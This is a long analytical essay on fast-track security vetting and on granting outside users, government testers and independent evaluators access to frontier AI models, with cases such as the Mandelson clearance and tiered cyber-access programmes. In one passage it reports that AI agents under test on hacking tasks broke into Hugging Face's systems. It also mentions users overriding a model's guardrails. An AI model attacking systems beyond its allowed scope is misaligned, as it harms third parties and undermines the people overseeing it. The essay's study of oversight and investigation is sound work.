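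Orpett (2025), in *Presidential Action on Security Clearance for White House Employees*, pointed out that this gave people the highest level of clearance without full investigations. The president could do this because the law on completed investigations allows exceptions that he permits, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) explains.

The six-month limit is stricter than the Department of Energy's rule for newcomers, which sets no number of days. The memorandum is otherwise much looser. It requires no minimum checks and sets no date for finishing the investigations, though other rules may still have applied. Nothing in it stops the Counsel from listing the same person again in the seventh month. The Counsel both chooses the people and decides whether to remove them, so nobody independent has to agree.

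An incoming administration has a slower route that keeps the full standards. Before an election, candidates can submit the names of transition staff, and investigators try to finish by the day after the vote. The winner can then submit nominees for senior posts. Using this route is voluntary, but submitting names late delays the clearances. Perez, Cohen and Lillis reported for CNN that Trump had helped cause the backlog he blamed. An AI developer should therefore ask when a manager first submitted the paperwork before accepting a long wait as grounds for an exception.

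### Peter Mandelson's appointment

Even a check that finishes in time may have little effect if everyone has already acted as though the person will pass. Peter Mandelson, a Labour politician, became UK ambassador to Washington in early 2025, and Prime Minister Keir Starmer dismissed him that September. The post required developed vetting, a deep check that the Foreign Office expects of its staff by default. In November 2024 the head of the civil service, Simon Case, advised Starmer that the safest course was to obtain clearance before announcing a political appointment. Starmer announced Mandelson's appointment on 20 December without that clearance.

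Sir Oliver Robbins became the Foreign Office's top official a month later. He told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the King had by then approved the choice of Mandelson and the US government had formally accepted it (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He said Mandelson already had access to the building and to low-classification computer systems, with occasional briefings at a higher classification. Mandelson had received a "Fit and Proper Person" exemption covering information up to Secret, according to a Foreign Office letter summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Interim Permanent Under-Secretary at the FCDO* (2026).

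Officials had debated whether to vet him at all, because he sat in the House of Lords. Robbins said the Cabinet Office thought vetting was unnecessary but the Foreign Office insisted on it. The Foreign Office said in its letter that both sides had doubts until 23 December, three days after the announcement. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Catherine Little, the Cabinet Office's top official, called the exchange "a very reasonable policy conversation".

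UK Security Vetting (UKSV), the agency that ran the checks, recommended on 28 January 2025 that the Foreign Office deny Peter Mandelson clearance. UKSV marked the case as a high concern, though it also described it as very borderline. Its form, reproduced in the UK Government's *Documents relating to the granting of Developed Vetting to Peter Mandelson*, offered the option of approval with risk management, which UKSV did not choose. The Foreign Office granted clearance the next day, subject to measures meant to manage the risks.

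The Foreign Office was entitled to depart from UKSV's recommendation, because UKSV only advises, and the department says it does so more than once a month. But neither Robbins nor his security director, Ian Collard, had read UKSV's report. Collard's team briefed him orally, he briefed Robbins, and Robbins understood that UKSV was "leaning towards" denial. Starmer told MPs that he learned of the recommendation only on 14 April 2026 (Westminster Brief) and that he would have stopped the appointment if he had known in time (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

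Robbins described constant calls from the Prime Minister's office asking when, never whether, the clearance would come. He was confident that this did not affect the decision. Collard also felt the pressure, but the Foreign Office does not think it influenced his judgement. They may be right, but outsiders have little way of checking. In July 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee reported that it had found no audit trail and "no evidence" of what the risk measures were, although Robbins had testified that the internal decision record lists them. In November the committee's chair was still asking which meetings the Foreign Office had kept Mandelson out of (*Dame Emily Thornberry comments on Mandelson papers*, 2026).

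The government argued that officials had followed due process. In a Commons debate reproduced by the MP Julian Lewis, a minister quoted Robbins's earlier evidence that the department normally makes outside appointments subject to clearance. That arrangement works only if the organisation can still refuse clearance. Robbins told the committee that by late January a refusal would have been "a very, very difficult problem" for ministers.

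The government will no longer announce diplomatic appointments before vetting is complete, according to the Cabinet Office's *Ministers order overhaul of Whitehall standards regime*. By June, a minister had told MPs that vetting now comes before all direct ministerial appointments, as Parallel Parliament records. The government has left the committee's other recommendations on vetting to a review by Sir Adrian Fulford, which was still unpublished in mid-October, according to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Mandelson report* (2026).

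An AI developer makes smaller commitments of the same kind. If it names the new engineer as the gateway's permanent owner, or promises a customer that she will work with them, it will find it much more awkward to act on a bad result in week six. Those announcements should wait until the final decision about her, and whoever makes that decision should read the written findings.

### Why a busy fast track defeats itself

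Exceptions also create demand for more exceptions, because each case that jumps the queue makes the others wait longer. A simple queueing model shows how fast this happens. In the model, one vetting team can finish an average of 10 cases a week, and an average of 9 arrive at random. The gaps between arrivals and the time each case takes both follow exponential distributions, so many are short and a few are long. A priority case goes ahead of all waiting cases but doesn't interrupt the one in progress.

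Without priorities, the average wait before the team starts a case is 9 ÷ [10 × (10 − 9)], or 0.9 weeks. If a share s of cases has priority, those cases wait 0.09 ÷ (1 − 0.9s) weeks on average, and the others wait ten times as long.

| Share with priority | Priority wait (weeks) | Wait for the rest (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 1.23 |
| 70% | 0.24 | 2.43 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 4.74 |
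| Everyone | 0.90 | – |

The average wait over all cases is 0.9 weeks in every row, because priority only moves waiting from some applicants to others. When the priority share rises from 30 to 70 per cent, the priority wait doubles and the ordinary wait rises from 9 days to 17. Calling a case urgent saves a manager about 8 days when the priority share is 30 per cent and about 15 days when it is 70 per cent, so the incentive to do it grows as more managers do it.

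A fast track can also add work, since the team may have to open the same file twice. If this added the equivalent of half a case a week, the average wait would rise from 0.9 to 1.9 weeks. If the team instead had enough staff to finish one more case a week, the wait would fall from 0.9 to about 0.4 weeks. If the team lost 60 per cent of its capacity, as the US government did, it could finish only 4 of the 9 cases arriving each week, and the backlog would grow by 5 cases a week regardless of the order in which it handled them.

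Real vetting teams also spend much of their time waiting for outsiders, so the exact figures won't apply to them, but the pattern should hold for any team that is nearly always busy.

An annual cap on fast-tracked cases helps stop exceptions from becoming routine. UKSV permits roughly 25 priority cases a year, according to Beyond the Vote's summary, and Mandelson's was one of them. In the model, 25 cases a year would delay everyone else by only about eight hours on average. A developer shouldn't turn away help during a live intrusion because it has used up its quota, but when it reaches the cap, senior managers should have to explain why and consider hiring more vetting staff.

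### Continuous vetting as a substitute

Some of the work in the queue is rechecking people who already have access, and automated record checks can take over part of it. If software handles one recheck among the model's nine weekly cases, the average wait falls to 0.4 weeks, the same reduction as from hiring.

Using continuous vetting instead of the first full check is more tempting and more dangerous. The developer would admit the engineer, enrol her in continuous vetting and wait for an alert. These systems search law-enforcement and other databases, so they can detect an arrest or, if they cover credit files, a series of unpaid debts.

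The Pentagon had enrolled 500,000 people in the programme by September 2017, and 48 of them, about 1 in 10,000, had lost their clearances over information that would otherwise have waited years for the next scheduled review. Several hundred more cases had been flagged for investigation. The rate could be low because few of these people were in trouble, or because the databases missed most of the trouble. Riechmann's report doesn't give the period over which the 48 lost their clearances, so an annual rate can't be calculated. The Pentagon planned to enrol up to a million people by the end of that year, and these early results are a poor guide to what the programme finds now.

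The officials who wanted continuous checks reasonably argued that nobody should wait five years to learn that a clearance holder is in financial trouble. But records often show trouble too late, since a default appears after months of missed payments and an arrest comes after the offence. Neither Ding's uploads at Google nor the messages that prosecutors attribute to Alfozan would have shown up in a credit file.

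Continuous vetting also repeats the kind of search the quick check has already done. If the databases did not show the engineer's foreign business on Friday, they probably won't show it on Monday, but a former colleague might mention it. She should still be enrolled from her first day, because enrollment costs little and could produce a useful alert in her second week. But a month without alerts doesn't replace a reference, so the owner of the reference check should not mark it complete on that basis.

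### Five measures for an auditor

An auditor can tell whether exceptions are becoming routine from a few numbers that any well-run fast track should already have. The thresholds here are judgements, and a small developer with few cases should review each case rather than rely on percentages.

| Measure | What a bad value looks like |
|---|---|
| Share of cases that used the fast track each quarter, by kind of access | Above about 30 per cent, or rising for three quarters in a row; for weights and safeguards, use in most months |
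| Deferred checks past their deadline while the person still has access, and the age of the oldest | Any without a written extension, or one older than the access period first approved |
| Share of provisional grants that the signers extended, and the number extended twice | More than half extended, or any second extension for the same emergency |
| Decisions that went against the vetting team's recommendation, with the reason for each | A missing reason, or nobody able to produce the count |
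| Time from a bad result to the closing of every account, and the share of these cases with a finished review | More than an hour, or any case without a review |

In the queue model, ordinary applicants already wait 37 per cent longer when 30 per cent of cases have priority, which is why the first threshold is there.

The second measure has to include open cases. If a team closes nine cases in 20 days each and leaves a tenth open for two years, its average for completed cases is still 20 days.

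The fourth should be easy to produce, but the Foreign Office admitted it has no comprehensive figures on how often it goes against UKSV's advice. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee considers it unacceptable to overrule security advice "to suit some other objective" (quoted in Paul, *Redactions to Mandelson files ‘too broad’, says watchdog*). A developer can't tell whether it does this unless someone records the objective each time it overrules advice.

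The British government declined to tell an MP how many "Fit and Proper Person" exemptions it granted in 2025 because it does not comment on security matters (UK Parliament, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2026). A company may have similar reasons not to publish its exemption totals, but it has no good reason to withhold them from its own auditor.

Staff can improve most of these numbers without improving the vetting, for example by setting generous deadlines or calling an extension a new request. The auditor should pick some closed cases at random, including a few that the team refused, and read the files. If a developer has had no bad results to time for the fifth measure, the auditor can set up a dummy account, send the duty officer a false alarm about it, and time how long the shutdown takes.

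## Fast access for outside users, evaluators and investigators

Many people who urgently need access to a frontier model don't work for its developer. A hospital that finds an intruder on its network may want to use a model to analyze the malware. A government may want to test a model before its release, and an investigator may want to know why one misbehaved. They seldom need the model's weights, so the developer can usually give them an account and close it if granting access was a mistake.

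Outsiders are harder to check than the developer's own staff because the developer has no personnel file on them. Besides confirming a person's identity, it has to find out whether the organisation is real and competent, whether the person works there, and what she intends to do. A security engineer with an excellent record could still be attacking a network without its owner's permission.

An outside tester's purpose also determines how much access she needs. OpenAI sorts its outside testing into evaluations of dangerous abilities, reviews of its methods, and testing by subject specialists. A methods reviewer may need only documents, so a developer could approve her within a day or two. A biologist who tries to get weapons advice from an unreleased model needs the same checks as an evaluator the developer employs.

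### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Attackers and defenders often ask a model for the same thing. Code that exploits a known flaw can be used to break into a system or to confirm that a patch works. The model can't reliably tell from the request who is asking, so OpenAI relaxes its refusals for users who have verified their identity.

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. According to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company added higher tiers in April for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

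By May the programme had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with a real, published software flaw. OpenAI has released newer models since, so the details may have changed.

| Level | Who gets it | What the model did in OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Any user | Refused to write code that exploits the flaw, or offered safer help such as a version scanner |
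| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Wrote the code, but declined to run it against a live target |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, after stronger verification | Ran the attack on a test server and reported details of the machine |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. An applicant who passes the stronger checks therefore gets a model that refuses less but may not be more capable.

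According to its help page, OpenAI may ask applicants for details of their organisation, its security abilities, the work they want to do and the account they will use, along with information that helps establish trust. Approval isn't automatic, and a commercial contract doesn't guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Since 1 June, individuals who use the most permissive models have also had to turn on phishing-resistant login protection, which makes it more likely that the person using the model is the one who passed the check. An organisation may instead attest that its own login system has such protection, in which case OpenAI relies on the organisation's word.

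Approved customers may not resell the access or build it into a product. OpenAI tells them to keep a separate account for internal security work, because people using a product that ran on the approved account might get the looser model without being vetted. Customers also don't automatically get "zero data retention", under which OpenAI doesn't store their questions or the answers. Misuse would be much harder to investigate without those records.

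The largest gap in vetting is confirming that users have permission to test their targets. Users may test only systems that they own or have explicit authority to test, but it is far easier to confirm an engineer's name than to confirm that a particular server's owner agreed. OpenAI wrote in May that expanding access responsibly would require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether the work is authorised. For its most permissive tier, a developer could ask for a signed letter from the owner and ring the owner on a published number. This would take about an hour during office hours and would catch false claims of permission, which a passport check cannot detect.

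The help page gives no waiting time, so a hospital shouldn't wait until an attack to apply. If it doesn't have access when an attack happens, it could call a security firm that does. The firm's staff may work on the hospital's network with the hospital's explicit permission, but they can't lend it their account.

### Anthropic's shorter list for Mythos

Anthropic was more restrictive with Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that only about 40 organisations had access in April. The law firm HSF Kramer describes them as security vendors and large technology companies, along with the US government, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic announced on 2 June that it was widening the group, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis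 by the British defence institute RUSI.

With 40 partners, a developer can talk to each security team and knows whom to call if something looks wrong. But the developer learns little about individual staff by approving their organisation. If each partner let 50 people use the model, 2,000 people would have access, some of them probably contractors. Unless Anthropic checked each person, it would rely on 40 personnel departments with different standards. It would at least need a list of named users from each partner, a ban on shared accounts, and notice when somebody leaves.

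A short list also shuts out people with a good reason to want the model. OpenAI argued in April that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The hospital in the example has as much at stake as a software company but was unlikely to be invited. Still, a short list seems reasonable for the first weeks of a model with new and poorly understood abilities, especially if the partners maintain software that hospitals use. The developer could handle urgent requests from everyone else by having a partner run the model for them, just as a vetted colleague types commands for the new engineer.

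### The export order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, which HSF Kramer calls essentially Mythos with safety guardrails added for public use. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter under the government's export-control powers. The letter, as quoted by RUSI, suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The suspension covered Anthropic's own foreign staff as well as its customers. The government was responding to reports that users could override Fable's guardrails and use the model for cyberattacks.

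Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. Its access controls couldn't distinguish US citizens from other users, so it disabled the affected models worldwide, even for American customers, although the order was aimed only at foreigners. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users, and on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, it lifted the controls. By then Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, had sued the government over the damage to its business.

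A fast track cannot check information that nobody has collected. Suppose Anthropic had 10 million users, an invented figure. To establish each user's nationality in 90 minutes, it would have had to check about 1,850 people per second, and some would have been asleep and unable to respond.

An ordinary identity check might not have helped either, because a driving licence can confirm a name without proving citizenship. Anthropic would also have needed to know whether an order about "foreign nationals" covered permanent residents, whom US export law generally treats like citizens.

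During the suspension, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes that this was to comply. Collecting this data from every user would do a lot of harm just to avoid one two-week disruption. The developer would hold millions of sensitive records that thieves would want, and it would exclude people who have no passport or don't want to show one to the developer.

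It might be better to require proof of nationality only for the models that a government is most likely to restrict, and to make it optional for users of other models. If another such letter arrived, users who had already proved they qualified could keep their access, and the developer would cut off only the rest. The developer would have to test this selective cutoff beforehand, because a company that has the right records but can't act on them within 90 minutes still has to cut off everyone.

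### Government testers before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order asking developers to show the government their most capable models early. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says officials get up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14.

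This timing affects other outsiders. If a developer counts independent evaluators among its trusted partners, they may have to wait until the officials finish and then work in whatever time is left before the launch.

The arrangement is voluntary, and much of it is secret. The National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The order has agencies use such tests to decide which systems count as a "covered frontier model", according to the privacy association IAPP. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, gives 1 August as the deadline for the framework that developers would join. Officials met the deadline, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that they had not published the framework. Neither the government nor the developer has to say whether a review took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's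 chief executive, said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process productive.

Outsiders therefore can't tell what standards a model has to meet, or who in government may use it. If officials object to a model based on a classified test, the developer may need staff with security clearances just to read the objection, and many of its engineers can't get them. A developer that expects to take part should know in advance which of its safety staff are eligible for clearance.

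Taking part didn't protect Anthropic either. HSF Kramer reports that the company had given the government an early look at its model and worked with officials on the risks before the June letter arrived.

### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also invited two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved.

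The terms are unusually well documented because OpenAI agreed that the researchers could describe them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the parties reached an agreement on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended. Two people from METR and one from Redwood started work at OpenAI that evening. They spent six days there over three visits and published their report on 26 August.

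OpenAI limited the inquiry to dates it chose. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which didn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the agents had got into the company's own systems. The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask staff for data. When the first visit ended, their unfinished draft stayed inside the company until OpenAI sent it to their outside accounts the next morning.

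These limits probably made it easier to admit three outsiders on the day they signed, since someone who sees only selected files can't take the rest. They also weakened the evidence. For the first two visits, the researchers worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. A later check by OpenAI indicated that these held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. METR had warned in its draft that it might be missing important events, and OpenAI collected a much fuller set for the third visit.

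METR had already set out the requirements for a thorough incident investigation in a proposal that The Decoder summarised. The table compares those requirements with what METR got.

| What METR says an investigator needs | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | It could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI had also withdrawn from its own researchers |
| Complete records of the agents' work | About 1,300 transcripts by the third visit, with small gaps |
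| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | None, since the agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training |

The investigators were using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and the model's cyber filters interfered with this work until OpenAI switched them off. Any developer could prepare for this by setting up an account for incident investigators in advance, with the exemptions they will need and a log of how they use them.

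OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report apart from the general scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while a private version had more than 100. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also admits that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its findings. Vetting doesn't address this problem, because even a trustworthy investigator has a reason to be gentle if her next invitation depends on the company's goodwill.

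Both groups were already working at OpenAI on something else, which may explain the quick start. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, for which each group sent one researcher. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and their OpenAI devices never left the building. The researchers wrote a 61-page report for the company but only a broad summary for the public, and they couldn't reveal what OpenAI had redacted.

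OpenAI does not appear to have published which background checks any of these people passed. If it ran only quick ones, the escorts and company devices were sensible ways to compensate.

### The evaluator's own security

An honest evaluator can still lose a developer's secrets if her employer's systems are weak. METR (2026) has described two near-misses of its own. In March, a thief stole a key to public AI models from an app that a METR researcher had put on the open internet. A fault in the app had silently turned off its login check. Over three weeks, the thief used about $600,000 worth of computing credit.

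METR was slow to notice partly because evaluators routinely send models huge numbers of requests and get odd errors back. It also wasn't paying for the credits, so it received no bill. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed its systems and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, an independent security researcher told METR about a bug that had exposed some outputs from non-public models to anyone who could exploit it. METR believes the attackers did not take those outputs.

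A background check on the researcher would not have prevented the March theft. She was careless with one key, and METR's precautions limited the damage because she had no access to anything sensitive. METR keeps data and keys for unreleased models behind internal barriers, separate from its work on public ones. A developer that needs to grant access quickly should therefore ask an evaluator which named people will hold the keys, where they will keep them, and who would notice unusual use. It can then vet those few people instead of the whole organisation.

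The developer can also help by building limits into the keys it issues. METR says it had no way to put a spending limit on the stolen key. A key that expired after two weeks and had a spending cap would have limited the loss, whatever METR's researcher did.

### How developers admit embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) recalls that Altman pledged on 12 September to do the same.

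Anthropic admitted a team from METR about a month later. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff got company computers, office space and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and must not own shares in the company they evaluate.

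Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR is the only evaluator at the top of Anthropic's three levels for outside evaluators. Anthropic's employees may talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. At the lowest level, an organisation such as the biosecurity group SecureBio does a narrower review and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

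OpenAI took another month to admit four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Depending on the task, they may see material including unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months and may publicly describe the limits of its access, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

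Critics think those limits are too tight. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's pledge.

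The companies have published more about evaluators' independence than about checks on their honesty. An evaluator who owns no shares could still sell what she learns, and AI companies worry that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has rules on a secure workplace, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The cooling-off periods presumably restrict what an assessor may do next. METR has people at both companies, so each company has to trust METR to stop its two teams from sharing secrets.

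A developer could give embedded evaluators the same background checks as employees with the same access. A four-month placement isn't an emergency, so there was time here for at least the quicker checks. But the developer shouldn't rely only on its ordinary judgement of character, because a security team that can refuse anyone it finds unsuitable could use that power to keep out a critic. The developer should give the evaluator's organisation a written reason for each refusal, and somebody outside the company should be able to review the decision.

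Limits on evaluators' conversations with employees deserve similar care. A list of approved employees protects secrets, but it also lets the company choose whom evaluators can interview. Anthropic's rule puts a few subjects off limits and leaves the rest open, which protects the most valuable secrets while hindering the evaluation less.

### Whether developers or a public body should decide

Developers currently make most of these decisions, and they have some advantages. They know what their models can do, can watch how people use them, and can close an account within minutes. A government office would probably have needed weeks for what OpenAI and METR arranged on 29 July. OpenAI also wants its decisions to follow clear, objective criteria that software can increasingly apply, which would leave less room for favouritism.

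RUSI doubts that this is enough. It accepts that there are good reasons to give people different levels of access, but it asks who sets the levels, on what published criteria, and what someone refused a higher level can do about it. Some security researchers who already have access say they don't understand what kind they have. The objection is strongest for evaluators and investigators, because a developer that selects them is choosing who examines it.

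The EU's AI Act offers an alternative. It allows the AI Office to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, and appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. The articles that grant these powers are public, but they leave a lot unspecified. The accompanying code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, and RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to be open with the AI Office because it is also their regulator.

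A public body isn't automatically fairer. The June letter, which came from a public authority, gave a company 90 minutes to comply with an order that affected customers worldwide. RUSI complains that the threshold for the American pre-release review is classified, so outsiders can't see whom the review covers or why. The government could publish the standard and a route of appeal without revealing the warning signs it looks for.

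Who should decide on access probably depends on the applicant. Developers are better placed to decide on customers, because there are thousands of these decisions and many are urgent. They should publish their criteria, and a hospital that is refused access should get a reason it can challenge. For incident investigators, a public body should decide before the next incident who qualifies and what records they may see. The developer would then only have to confirm the investigators' identities and hand over prepared accounts.
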